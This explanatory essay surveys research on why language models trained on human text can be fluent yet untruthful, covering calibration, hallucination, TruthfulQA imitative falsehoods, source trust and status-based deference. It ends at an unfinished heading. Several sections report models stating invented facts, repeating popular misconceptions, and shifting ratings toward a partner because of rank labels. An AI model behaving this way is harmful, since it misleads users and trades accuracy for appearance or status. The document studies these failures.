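# Fluency and Truth-Tracking in Language Models Trained on Human Text

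## What fluency, accuracy and truth-tracking mean

A large language model is a computer system that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People wrote the text for many reasons, such as to inform, persuade, impress or belong. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it, and what it produces usually reads like the work of a competent writer but may be false.

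Fluency is how grammatical, coherent and natural a text is, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers or verdicts that are correct on a set of questions. Truth-tracking is the degree to which a model's assertions change with what is true and stay the same when only the wording, the speaker or the audience changes. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another, and what it learns from helps explain why.

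### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. For example, "DEEPSEEK" becomes D/EEP/SEE/K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a simplified model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

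Pretraining is the process that makes these probabilities good. At each position in the training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes minus the logarithm of it. The average over all T positions is the loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

The loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text above continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". The loss would be zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average loss, then moves on to more text. One openly available training collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedic material and social media.

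The loss formula has no term for whether a text is true. When a training text reads "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf", the loss falls as the model gives more probability to "Virginia", and if a web page credits the book to someone else, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to that wrong name. Pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Facts still affect the loss indirectly when they help to predict what people write.

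### From base model to assistant

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same loss, but on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, each training example has a context and two possible continuations, one of which a rater (usually a person) has marked as better. Developers then use reinforcement learning or a related method to make the preferred continuation more likely. They also train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

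Automatic checks reward correct results, at least on tasks that can be checked this way, while ratings reward what the rater liked. A rater who cannot check a claim has to judge it mostly by how it reads.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, whether stated by the model or computed from its probabilities, matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every confidence level c.

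Calibration is harder to measure for language than for rain forecasts, because one answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question many times and used a second model to group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. They tested models from several families, with half a billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either.

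Nobody trains base models for calibration on meanings, so the result needs explaining. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its preferred answers would reduce the loss, and pretraining will probably make such an easy improvement. But to make this correction, the model must in effect be able to predict its answer before it starts writing. This is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet, and the argument then no longer predicts good calibration. Only one step of the argument is fully proved. The others rest on proofs of weaker statements and on the experiments, so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

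Reinforcement learning optimises something other than this loss, which removes the pressure towards calibration. For OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, histograms that Kalai and colleagues reprint show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. So the finding about base models concerns their confidence and doesn't show how well they separate true claims from false ones.

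### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Shao (2025) stresses in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that such errors, unlike lies and propaganda, can arise without any human intent to deceive.

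The right response to the birthday question was abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Researchers now treat abstention as a separate ability with its own metrics and benchmarks, according to the survey of earlier work in *I-CALM* (2026). Much of that work concerns questions that have no supportable answer, where abstaining is the only correct response. A model need not be very capable to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out how far to rely on it.

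### Where fluency and accuracy separate

Kalai and colleagues' examples of invalid outputs include "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which is badly spelled but makes no factual claim, and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29", which is correct English but gives the wrong date. Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. One-off details don't follow such patterns, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that base models must get some of them wrong.

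An accuracy score counts right answers regardless of style, but it does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 24% accuracy for its o4-mini model and 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%.

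### Tracking, from philosophy to measurement

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to distinguish knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. Suppose a traveller in the desert sees a mirage and concludes that there is water ahead, and by luck there is. The belief is true, but the traveller would have held it even if there had been no water. Nozick therefore required, in addition to true belief, that the person would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true. The first condition is met if, among the situations where the claim is false, the person does not believe it in those most like the actual one.

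Most epistemologists now reject that condition as a requirement on knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains. It implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, because such a victim would also believe he wasn't one. This is a serious problem for a definition of knowledge but matters much less for a measurement, since we can measure how closely a model's verdicts follow the truth over an ordinary range of claims without deciding whether anyone can rule out such a demon.

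Sherrilyn Roush restated Nozick's conditions as probabilities, a step towards measuring them. Arló-Costa (2006) sets out her version in *Tracking Truth*, a review of her book of the same name. The probability of believing a claim given that it is true and the probability of not believing it given that it is false must both exceed 0.95. A belief that meets both conditions is robust. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*, Roush returns to Socrates' traveller on the road to Larissa, who gets there just as well with a true belief as with knowledge. She notes that the traveller might meet a misleading sophist or find road works on the way.

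For a language model, endorsement can stand in for belief. The model endorses a claim if it answers "true" when asked whether the claim is true. This avoids the dispute over whether models represent truth internally. An experimenter then measures the share of true claims that the model endorses (t) and the share of false claims that it endorses (f). The difference, t − f, measures tracking. It is 1 for a model that endorses every true claim and no false ones, and 0 for a model that endorses true and false claims at the same rate, including one that abstains on everything.

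Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities obey a different logic from Nozick's "if it were false", so Roush is in effect answering a different question. A similar problem arises in testing a model, because an experimenter can't make Paris stop being the capital of France and then ask again. The experimenter has to compare "Paris is the capital of France" with a different sentence, such as "Lyon is the capital of France". If the false sentences in a test are also odder or rarer, a model can sort them by oddness and score well on t − f without tracking truth. A sound test therefore matches its true and false claims on everything except truth.

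The two rates also cover only half of the definition. To test whether verdicts stay the same across wordings, speakers and audiences, evaluators have to present the same claim in several ways and count how often the verdict changes. They have to count these changes for each claim, because changes in opposite directions can leave both rates the same.

### How one accuracy figure hides a failure to track

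Two hypothetical models, A and B, label every claim true or false. Model A labels 90% of true claims and 85% of false claims as true. Model B labels 80% of true claims and 10% of false claims as true. If a share q of the claims on a test is true, and a model labels a share t of the true claims and a share f of the false claims as true, its accuracy is q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

| | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Difference | Accuracy if 90% of claims are true | Accuracy if 50% are true |
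|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 81% | 85% |
| Endorses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 90% | 50% |

On the test where 90% of claims are true, A earns 81 points from the true claims and 1.5 from the false ones, while B earns 72 and 9. A therefore scores higher, 82.5 to 81, although it accepts nearly every claim. A program that always answered "true" would beat both. When true and false claims are equally common, the formula reduces to (1 + t − f)/2, so accuracy ranks the models exactly as tracking does, and A does barely better than a coin flip. A scores higher than B only on tests where more than about 88% of the claims are true.

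Weather forecasters met this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884 John Park Finley published tornado forecasts for the United States that were 96.6% correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR, lists 2,803 forecasts and 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley had predicted. The two rates are a fairer measure of his forecasts, and a more favorable one. He forecast a tornado in 55% of the cases where one occurred and in 2.6% of the cases where none did, a difference of about 52 points, while the difference for the constant forecast is zero. The episode prompted Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle to propose several new indices, which Beh, in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, counts among the first serious attempts to quantify how two categories are associated.

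The difference can also mislead when reported alone, so it is better to report both rates. A model with rates of 95% and 25% has the same 70-point gap as model B, but would be a worse choice for screening medical claims, where accepting a falsehood may do more harm than missing a truth. Model B would fail Roush's 0.95 threshold on both conditions, so a large gap shows a good degree of tracking but not knowledge in her sense.

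Neither rate depends on how well a model writes. Model A might write better prose, and a user who happened to ask only about true claims would find it the more reliable of the two. The question for each part of training is therefore whether it improves fluency, improves tracking, or improves one while worsening the other.

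## How predicting human text teaches a model about the world and its writers

Pretraining rewards better prediction, however a model achieves it. Grammar and stock phrases are often enough to predict the next token, but some tokens are hard to predict without information about whatever produced the text. The figures in a laboratory report depend on what the instruments measured, the output of a computer program depends on what the program does, and the last line of a proof follows from the lines above it. What a columnist writes next depends on what the columnist knows and wants readers to think. A model that captures some of these causes will predict such text better than one that captures only patterns of words, so pretraining pushes models towards capturing them, as far as their size and data allow.

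### How much prediction can demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training to predict text keeps pushing a model to improve even after it matches the abilities of the people who wrote the text. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large primes can write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it, which becomes extremely hard as the primes grow. Researchers can copy their results into a paper, while a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. The model also has only a limited number of computing steps per token, even for prose that someone polished for days.

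People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character and guesses which errors the character will make, without needing to be as error-prone herself. Like the actress speaking her character's lines, a model can reproduce the errors it predicts, so better prediction alone need not produce truthful text.

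Several commenters accepted that predicting human text has no ceiling at human ability but rejected Yudkowsky's statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human". One objected that being human has no such ceiling either, since more intelligent people are better at predicting things and at achieving their goals. Defenders read the essay as claiming only that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and one added that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. This narrower claim is sound, but it concerns only what training rewards, and experiments are needed to find out what a given model has learned.

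### Evidence for learned world models

Programs are convenient to study because their meaning is exact. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text included five pairs of grids that showed the robot's world before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

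The model learned to write correct programs late in training. For the first half of training, its output was often repetitive, and about 10% of its programs were correct. Over the next quarter, the programs became varied and the model got much better at predicting program text, but the share of correct programs rose only to 25%. That share passed 90% in the final quarter.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. As the model wrote a program, the probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Their average accuracy was 63% for the simplest type of probe and 82% for the most complex. A probe might get such results even if the model stored only a list of commands, by working out the robot's position from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant,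 so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They worked out where the robot would then have been and trained new probes on the same internal activity. If that activity contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have been just as accurate, but the accuracy of the middle type fell from 79% to 67%. The model's activity therefore carried some information about the robot's actual state, which the training text never showed.

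Such world models can be seriously incomplete. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* reports that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York. The model gave usable directions, but the map of Manhattan the researchers reconstructed from it had flyovers and street connections that do not exist. When the prompt included road closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes. The philosopher Ben Levinstein describes such world models as hypotheses about parts of the world, and notes that they work alongside shallower rules of thumb.

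Unlike most human text, Jin and Rinard's training text was also guaranteed to be accurate, since every program in it did what its grids showed.

### Inferring the writer

Writers contradict one another, and many of their opinions are false. A common objection is therefore that a model trained to imitate them might learn what people say without forming a coherent picture of the world. The usual reply is that research papers, log files and industry reports all describe the same reality, so a model can predict them better by learning its structure. Fact and fiction also tend to differ in style. The objection and the reply are compatible, because a model can keep contradictory accounts apart if it can tell which writers are likely to give each one.

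*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements (A), a third believe a different set (B), and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed writer. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles the model wrote, 31% fitted an A writer, 33% fitted a B writer, and 36% fitted only a writer who believed everything. A probe on the model's activity at the fifth statement of an article identified the type of writer with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. Individual articles were mostly coherent, but Andreas concludes that the model as a whole had no belief about its toy world.

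Something similar happens with real text. Andreas recounts that in 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the model predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting its value high or low changed the attitude of the reviews the model wrote. Andreas also gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong.

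If knowing the source makes text easier to predict, supplying the source should speed up training, and *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that it does. Models given each document's web address predicted the text better from the start, and after 60 billion tokens they did as well on later tests as ordinarily trained models did after 100 billion. Adding a score for each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones, so grouping documents by source is apparently enough. The model may also learn which groups are more useful, but the speed-up alone doesn't show that it does.

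### A worked example with two kinds of writer

Suppose that a question has one true answer and one popular false answer. Informed writers give the true answer 95% of the time and misinformed writers 20% of the time, and 70% of the writers are informed. A model that cannot tell them apart and predicts perfectly will give the true answer a probability of

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725

Now suppose that the text contains a cue, such as a turn of phrase, that is four times likelier to come from a misinformed writer. The odds that the writer is informed fall from 7 to 3 to 7 to 12, or a probability of about 37%. The probability of the true answer becomes

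(7/19) × 0.95 + (12/19) × 0.2 ≈ 0.48

The false answer is now slightly more likely than the true one. The model has learned something correct about the writer, which improves its prediction, without learning anything false about the subject. The figures below assume that the cue appears in 10% of informed writers' texts and 40% of misinformed writers' texts.

| | Texts with the cue | Texts without the cue | All texts |
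|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts | 19% | 81% | 100% |
| Probability of the true answer, cue ignored | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Probability of the true answer, cue used | 47.6% | 78.3% | 72.5% |
| Loss, cue ignored | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Loss, cue used | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Using the cue lowers the loss in both groups of texts. Averaged over all texts, a model that samples its answers from its predicted probabilities is exactly as accurate as before, but its errors now fall where the misinformed writers' errors fall. A model that always gives the most likely answer goes from being right every time to being wrong on the 19% of texts that contain the cue. In this case, the model predicts the texts better by imitating their errors more closely. The opposite cue, which informed writers are four times as likely to use as misinformed writers, would raise the probability of the true answer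 to about 88%.

A model that gives the most likely answer can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the chess games of players rated no higher than 1000. It played at a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always chose the move it gave the highest probability. This works as a majority vote, in which the players' differing mistakes cancel out. Drawing moves at random from the predicted probabilities does not cancel these mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a model playing this way cannot do better on average than the best player if all the players contribute equally. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the cancelling of errors "skill denoising"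 and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can surpass its training data, skill selection and skill generalization.

A model trained on conflicting answers can learn to favor the correct ones when the errors are random, but may not when the errors follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59%, measured against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct one got 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the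 small shortfall to the length of the solutions. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast. When solutions by the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

These small models modestly favoured the truth over scattered errors, but did not favour it over consistent ones, with one exception. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, the correct solution kept a small advantage, which Krestnikov cannot explain. Popular misconceptions are closer to consistent errors, because many people repeat the same one.

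### Truthful personas

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses "persona" to mean the set of traits, values and habits of style that persist across one speaker's documents. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to groups of writers. Writers who are usually right may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learned to recognise this group could write as its members would, even on a subject where the training text contained both true and false answers.

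Joshi and colleagues asked Alpaca, an early assistant model, questions that people often answer wrongly. A probe that read the model's activity at the end of the question could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. So the question itself, perhaps through its style or a false assumption in it, had already made a truthful answer more or less likely.

They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of these questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human evaluators. Training on false answers lowered the automatic figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia lowered it to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. However, many of the questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is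 often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that the model learned something general that transfers between topics, but weaker evidence that what it learned is truthfulness.

An artificial corpus allowed a cleaner test of where such a persona comes from. Invented agents wrote equations using operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. In the other, each agent was right about a different subset. Models trained on the first version extended a reliable agent's truthfulness to an operator they had never seen that agent use. Models trained on the second did not, and they gave false answers even for the most truthful agent. If real models work the same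 way, truthfulness can carry over to new subjects only to the extent that people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others and write in recognisably similar ways.

Post-training seems to build on these personas. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a proposal by Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports part of this proposal. In OLMo-3, an open model, patterns of internal activity linked to four character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the model's behaviour after post-training.

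### Learning which sources to trust

Cues about the writer affect what a model writes, and they may also affect how much it learns from a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two random strings of letters as "sources". They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that an invented alias stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers about the alias. Statements marked with one string always agreed with the answers, while those marked with the other never did.

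In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements marked with one string or the other, but without questions or answers. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable string, although nothing in the second stage showed which string was reliable. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one, and they are unsure why. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the main effect occurs because the model infers how reliable a source is from how well the source's statements account for other training data.

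"Reliable" here means useful for predicting the rest of the training text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) show in *Formality is Favored* that models can learn to favour some kinds of text over others as a result. The researchers trained models on biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person two contradictory biographies in different styles. A model based on LLaMA 2 favoured the facts from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts in 64% of comparisons, and facts from correctly spelled texts over those from badly spelled ones in 60%. The preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

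To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented newspapers and varied how often each agreed with the other biographies. Models came to favour the newspaper that agreed with the majority, including on people about whom there was no other evidence. With equal support for both, they showed almost no preference. Following the majority is a sensible strategy when most writers are right and make different mistakes. But on a popular misconception the source that corrects the error is the one that disagrees with the majority, and a model that judges sources this way would learn less from it. (The next section deals with how models respond to a speaker's rank and credentials in a conversation.)

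A model must also use what it learns about who is reliable. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points to research on real news outlets that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgement. The same research found that a single rating per source is too crude, since credibility depends on the claim.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

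In 2021 GPT-3 answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and better prediction would reduce such errors. But better prediction can make a model more likely to produce imitative falsehoods, which are false answers it gives because people often write them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a test to measure these falsehoods.

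TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those that it consistently got right. This left 437, and they wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and for this reason they also scored whether each answer was informative.

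| | Best GPT-3 result | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The questions deliberately targeted GPT-3's weaknesses, so 58% does not estimate its general truthfulness. Larger models were generally less truthful on the test (a later section covers newer models). When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so awkward wording alone does not explain their errors.

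Scores have risen a great deal since 2021. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b scored about 85% when it rewrote its answers with access to retrieved documents. The 2021 setting was different, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The questions and reference answers have also been public for five years, and later models may have seen them in training. A high score today shows that a model avoids these well-known misconceptions, but it is weaker evidence that the model avoids errors nobody has listed yet.

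### Telling what someone believes from what is true

If models represent what writers believe, they should be able to report a false belief without endorsing it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested how well models separate belief, knowledge and fact. For the full study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, they turned 1,000 sentences from ten subjects into 13,000 questions for 24 models. Half the sentences were true, and half had a detail changed to make them false. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the sentence is true.

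Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand* that GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the false claim when they should have confirmed that the user believed it. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%.

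James Zou, the study's senior author, takes the results to mean that models lack a good mental model of their users. Another finding complicates this interpretation. The newer models were right 95% of the time when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "James" or "Mary", but only 62.6% of the time when it belonged to the user. So they can usually separate a belief from the truth, at least in simple sentences, but often fail when the belief is the user's. The researchers suggest that training for accuracy and helpfulness has left models with a tendency to correct the user, which would make post-training partly responsible.

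The same study shows a large improvement in tracking on plain facts. GPT-3.5 recognised nearly 90% of the true sentences but less than half of the false ones. If we count each false sentence it missed as endorsed, it endorsed true sentences at a rate less than 40 percentage points higher than false ones. OpenAI's o1 recognised 94.4% of the true sentences and 98.2% of the false ones, which makes the same gap about 93 points. Both models are now old, and because o1 had gone through extensive post-training, its result cannot show how much of the improvement came from better prediction.

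## How models respond to rank, credentials and audience

A status cue is a sign of a person's rank, credentials, education or prestige. Writers may state it outright, as in "Professor" or "junior trainee", or convey it through style. These cues help predict text because people treat one another differently according to rank. An email to a judge opens differently from one to a younger brother, and in meeting minutes the director's proposal is more likely to be adopted than the intern's.

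Sociologists explain much of this with expectation states theory. They developed it to account for why some people working on a shared task soon talk more and win more arguments than others (Barkett, 2026, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*). Often these are the people with the higher-ranking occupation, gender or race, even when that has no bearing on the task. According to the theory, group members form expectations about how useful each person's contributions will be. They give more chances to speak to people they expect more from, and judge those people's suggestions more favourably, which makes the expectations look correct.

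A model can lower its loss by learning these patterns. Suppose that in a collection of hospital transcripts, the junior doctor gives way in 80% of disagreements with a senior one. A model that ignores rank, and so gives each doctor a 50% chance of giving way, has an average loss of 0.69 on the outcome, while a model that uses rank has a loss of 0.50. The improvement is the same whether the senior doctors were always or never right. The model can learn who tends to be right only from text that depends on the correct diagnosis.

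People often confuse three claims about models and status. The first is that a model detects status, meaning that its internal activity or its output differs with status cues. The second is that it changes its answers because of status, so that it supports the same claim more or less depending on who makes it or who is asking. The third is that it seeks status, by acting to raise its own standing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could detect rank without changing any answer, and could defer to every professor without acting to raise its own rank.

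### Detecting status from style

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, offer evidence that models detect expertise from writing alone. They took about 90 questions and prepared correct answers in several styles, from a high-school student's to a professor's, without naming any writer. They then subtracted a model's average internal activity on the student-style answers from its average on the professor-style ones, which gave a direction in that activity that roughly corresponds to expert style. When they removed this direction, misleading hints from people with expert titles misled the model less. The model therefore seems to represent expert style and expert titles in partly the same way. However, the professor-style answers were also more technical and more confident, so the direction may capture those qualities as much as expertise.

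Social class is harder to pick up from a short text. For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities about poverty and frugality, and from communities about hobbies such as golf and sailing. On Reddit, the hobby groups used longer words and more determiners (words such as "the"), while the poverty and frugality groups used more verbs, pronouns and adverbs. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and compared the models' continuations with the originals on 94 features of style.

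The models' continuations varied only slightly with the original writer's style, even when the prompt asked the model to match it. When the prompt named the writer's class, the models often produced caricature, using shorter words than the poorer communities used and longer words than the richer ones did. So the models had learned associations between class and style, but mostly applied them when the prompt named the class. They may still have detected the style in other cases, since a model can detect a feature without reproducing it. The study inferred class from the topics people discussed, not from their incomes.

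### Deference between models

Barkett's experiments test whether rank changes models' answers. They adapt a 1972 study in which Joseph Berger and colleagues told enlisted members of the US Air Force that their partner held a different rank from their own. Seated in separate booths, each person judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, saw the partner's choice and then chose again. The two areas were so nearly equal that the choice was almost a guess. The theory behind the study predicted that people would switch more often if they believed their partner outranked them.

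Barkett replaced the people with separate runs of language models and the rectangles with film reviews. Two models read the same review and each rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. The last prompt described taking the partner's judgement into account as "both legitimate and valuable". Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards the partner's first rating. Each of the six conditions had about 500 trials.

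| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano with itself | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano with itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

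Labeling identical models as junior and senior produced a gap of 35 percentage points between them. Compared with models labeled as equals, the junior deferred 15 points more often and the senior 18 points less often.

The labels mostly had little effect when the models were unequal in capability. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label, and labeling it the senior did not reverse the hierarchy. The only large effect was on GPT-4.1-nano, whose deference fell from 76% to 37% when it was the senior. Barkett concludes that capability matters more than status, and suggests that the models implicitly sense their relative abilities.

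There may be a simpler explanation. With equal labels, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost as often as the reverse (76% against 78%), which would be surprising if ability decided who deferred. The prompts printed in the thesis don't identify a model's partner, so each model had little more than a single number to judge the other's ability by. The measure also counts deference only when the two first ratings differ. Two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do, which by itself would reduce deference between copies. The design did not pair GPT-3.5-turbo with itself, which would have shown whether that model ever responds to labels.

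The labels were also unusually explicit, naming one model the "senior expert and team leader" and specifying whose judgement took precedence. An earlier version that gave only credentials and experience produced a 6-point gap, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Barkett infers that the models respond mainly to instructions about whose opinion counts, and much less to social signals. The 35-point gap therefore partly measures how well GPT-4.1-nano follows instructions.

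Both models came from OpenAI and were small or old even in January 2026. The task also limits the findings. A film review has no single correct rating, so the experiments show when a model moved towards its partner's rating but not whether the move made its own rating better.

### Deference on questions with right answers

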